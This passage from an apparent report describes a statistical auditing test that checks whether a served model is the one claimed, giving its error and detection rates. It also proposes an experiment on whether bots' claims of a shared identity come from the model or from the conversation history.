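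One reply is weak evidence, since an honest model's reply scores lowest a fifth of the time. The auditor therefore tests k replies and adds up −2 ln(u) across them. For four replies, the test rejects the model if the total exceeds 15.5, which happens to honest models 5 percent of the time. If all four suspect replies score lowest and V is 0.5 each time, every u is 0.1 and the total is 18.4, so the test rejects the model.

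With Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol as the claimed models, the test wrongly rejected 5.6 percent of honest conversations and caught 81 percent of conversations with a substitute model. It took 16 extra requests per conversation, which cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. In a later analysis, regenerating more references per reply raised detection from 29 percent with one reference to 51 percent with two and 82 percent with four.

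The references must come from the same version of the model with the same settings. When Tian collected them two to four days late, the test rejected 3 of 24 honest conversations. Detection also varied by pair, from 97 percent when GPT-6 Luna replaced Sol to 57 percent when MiniMax M3 did. A fixed threshold based on recent honest conversations caught 77 percent. The test isn't clearly more sensitive than that, but it has the advantage of not requiring a collection of such conversations.

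LINEUP favors the disposition view for the same reason the matched questions do. It can work only because models that have read the same history still write differently. In the invented table, it compares A and B within one column, where they differ by 20 points, and does not measure the 50-point difference between the columns.

An experimenter could adapt the idea to the bots that called themselves one being by sending the logged requests to Opus again and to several other models, then scoring how strongly each reply claims a shared identity. Opus would need to write new replies because people remembered the original ones for being unusual. If Opus regularly ranks highest on histories from many servers, the behavior belongs partly to Opus. If the other models make the same claim about as strongly, the history explains it.
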